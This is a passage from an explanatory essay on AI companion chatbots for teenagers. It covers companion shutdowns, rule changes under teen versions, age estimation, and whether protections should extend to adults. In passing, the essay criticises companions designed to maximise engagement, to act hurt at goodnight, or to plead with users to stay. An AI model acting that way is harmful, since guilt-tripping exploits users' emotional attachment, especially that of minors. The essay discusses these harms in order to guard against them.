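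Jonas has an obvious stake in the matter, but her prediction is plausible, and researchers could test it by finding out where Character.AI's young users went after November 2025. Steyer's objection is strongest against companions designed to keep people using them, and much weaker against a chatbot that helps a boy work out what to say to his father without prolonging the conversation. A changed companion can probably keep much of its value, since adolescents in the study of two chatbots still found the transparent one helpful.

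Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that treats the end of a relationship with a companion as something to prepare for, with notice, support during the change and a copy of the conversations. A user who has panicked during an ordinary outage needs more than a message that the service has ended. A company that removes a companion might announce the date some weeks ahead, let users export their characters and tell them where to find a person to talk to. The character shouldn't deliver a tearful farewell.

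Changing a companion overnight can hurt in the same way. OpenAI can move an existing ChatGPT account into the teen version after a new age estimate, and it explains why in an email and a prompt. A seventeen-year-old whose chatbot called her "darling" yesterday may feel that it has lost affection for her. The rule against endearments may still be right, but the chatbot should be able to tell her that the company changed the rules and that she did nothing wrong.

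### Rules for minors or rules for everyone

Many of the best protections don't need to depend on age. Neither adults nor children benefit from a companion that acts hurt when they say goodnight. Adults also grieve when a company deletes a character, as Mike did when he lost Anne, and they too would benefit from notice and a copy of their chats. If every user had these protections, a wrong age estimate would do less damage, and nobody would have to prove their age to get them.

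Extending every rule to adults would go too far. Some adults want a companion that talks like a lover, know what it is and are entitled to choose it. A ban on affection would take that away from them to protect teenagers who got past the age check. A reasonable compromise would be to make the restrained version the default for everyone and let verified adults turn on romance and sexual role-play. The companion could still be barred from pleading with any user to stay, since even adults who enjoy its affection don't need to be made to feel guilty for leaving.

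OpenAI currently moves users out of the teen version once their verified date of birth shows they have turned 18. A girl who has talked to ChatGPT every night since she was fifteen will lose its strictest limits on her eighteenth birthday, though she will probably be about as attached to it as before.
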